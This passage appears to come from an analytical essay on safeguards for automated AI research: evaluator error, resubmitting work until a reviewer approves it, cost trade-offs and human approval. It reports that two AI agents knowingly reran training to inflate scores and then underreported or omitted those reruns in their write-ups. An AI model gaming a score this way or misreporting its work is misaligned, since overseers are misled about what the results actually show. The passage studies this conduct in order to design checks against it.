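If the drafts' true quality and the evaluator's errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of one point, the highest-scoring draft will score about 2.6 points above average. Its true quality will be only about 1.3 points above average. Choosing that draft is still worthwhile, but half of its apparent improvement is error.

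Even a strict evaluator can eventually approve a flawed proposal if the system keeps rewriting and resubmitting it. If each rewrite had an independent 19.9% chance of approval, the average under the strict prompt, at least one of five versions would pass 67% of the time (1 − 0.801⁵). The real figure would be lower because verdicts on versions of the same proposal are not independent. The subagent that reviewed the drafts for Kirgis and colleagues never approved one.

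Agents may also look for ways to raise a score without improving the work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better way of training language models. The researchers compared the models' results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

Both agents struggled and repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (checkpoints are saved copies of a model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

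After the researchers excluded the gains from reruns and adjusted for Sol's slower training, its method achieved 15% of the published method's improvement. Fable 5's method achieved none.

The target in this test was a measured score. A model's verdict may be even easier to inflate, since it can depend on the writing as well as the results. Persuasive rewrites by Ji and colleagues inflated the verdicts of weaker judges. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had to satisfy a review, and they did not misreport their results in this way. But their study used different models and tasks from this test, so the kind of target may not explain the difference.

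Training a model to earn good verdicts could make the problem worse. *Reinforcement learning* makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, whether that was a better experiment or a more convincing defense of a bad one. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable evaluator of research could drive rapid progress through such training. But the evaluator would have to remain reliable as the model learned to write papers that it rated highly, which is harder than judging ordinary submissions.

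Neither study trained a model on an evaluator's verdicts, so they are evidence only about what agents do when they revise their work or pursue a score. Trehan and Chopra suspect that training models to please people already makes the models too optimistic about their results. They didn't test this, and the Qwen result in SoundnessBench counts against it.

### What the safeguards cost and catch

Research systems can use several safeguards, which catch quite different problems:

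| Safeguard | Cost | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap trial experiment | A small part of the full run | Crashes, unrealistic computing needs, broken baselines | Real but small effects |
| Mechanical checks | Some programming, then very little per paper | Numbers that don't match the logs, missing runs, unreported reruns | A badly chosen experiment |
| Separate evaluator | Nothing to about $60 per paper for the tools that Kirgis and colleagues used | Many of the flaws that experts find | Which flaws matter most, and work that never happened |
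| Human approval | Minutes for a short plan, days for a thorough review of a paper | Poor choices of data, unsupported conclusions | Problems that people lack the time or expertise to find |

A small trial is a good way to find out whether an experiment will run at all. Trehan and Chopra recommend running tests at various scales before the full experiment. Such tests would probably have shown that the six-hour plan was impossible.

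A small trial often can't show whether an idea works. Suppose a method improves results by half a standard deviation. With ten runs of the new method and ten of the old, a standard test would detect the improvement less than 20% of the time. With 64 runs of each, it would do so about 80% of the time. Both agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours, after tests that were too small to justify it.

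Mechanical checks might have caught several of the failures above. A program can count random seeds, reruns and empty answers, and it can compare the numbers in a paper with the logs. It could also have warned both agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study that their papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit. These checks need complete logs that the agent can't alter, and they can't show whether an accurately reported experiment was worth running.

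A separate evaluator works better if the agent can't choose which verdict to believe. A fresh copy of the same model at least starts without the agent's history of decisions, and a model from another company may miss somewhat different problems. But different models share many errors, as they did in the panels that Mueller and colleagues tested, so each additional evaluator helps less than the last.

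Trehan and Chopra advise giving evaluators raw logs and original data instead of summaries. Evaluators could then notice missing runs or degenerate output, but each review would take longer and cost more.

Human approval is the most labor-intensive safeguard, and having an average model screen proposals first doesn't reduce the work much. In the example with 20 sound proposals out of 100, screening with the standard prompt would cut the number people have to read by only 22, to 78. If their errors were unrelated to the model's, they would approve about 11 sound proposals, instead of 12 without screening.

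People's time is therefore better spent on expensive or hard-to-reverse steps, such as starting a large experiment or publishing a result. Cheaper checks can come first. A person deciding whether to fund a full run would then have the trial results and a report on the logs, as well as the agent's own account.

### When a weak filter still pays

A weak filter can be useful, and when experiments are cheap enough, a system may not need one. Suppose that every experiment costs one unit and that running a sound one is worth V units. Flawed experiments are worth nothing, but later checks catch them, so they waste only their own cost. For the 100 proposals with 20 sound ones, the net benefit is:

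net benefit = V × number of sound experiments run − total number run

| Value of a sound experiment (V) | No filter | Standard prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units | −20 | −4 | +6 |
| 10 units | +100 | +106 | +49 |
| 20 units | +300 | +290 | +122 |

When experiments are expensive relative to their potential benefit, only the strict prompt yields a net gain. The standard prompt is best in the middle row. In the last row, running every proposal is best, because the standard prompt saves 22 experiments but loses two sound proposals that are worth more.

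These results depend heavily on the later checks. If people believed every flawed result, and each one led to ten units of wasted work, all three options would end in a net loss even in the last row. Running everything would be the worst, with a loss of 500 units.

This helps explain why automated research has done best on tasks where a program can score the results. Kirgis and colleagues list several such successes. In one, agents beat a human baseline at speeding up the training of a small language model. Another system, AlphaEvolve, uses a language model to propose changes to programs, keeps the ones that score well, and has improved on earlier results in mathematics and computing. Such systems can tolerate many bad ideas from the model because each idea is easy to test, and testing soon exposes the ones that were wrongly approved.

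An automatic score still needs protection from the agent trying to raise it. Fable 5 and Sol inflated their scores with reruns. A lab could guard against this by repeating the winning method with random seeds that weren't used to choose it.

Automation can also be useful where a person can check the output at a glance. Epoch now partly automates making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on its first try. Epoch removed that task from its test, which it reserves for work that models can't yet do to its standard.
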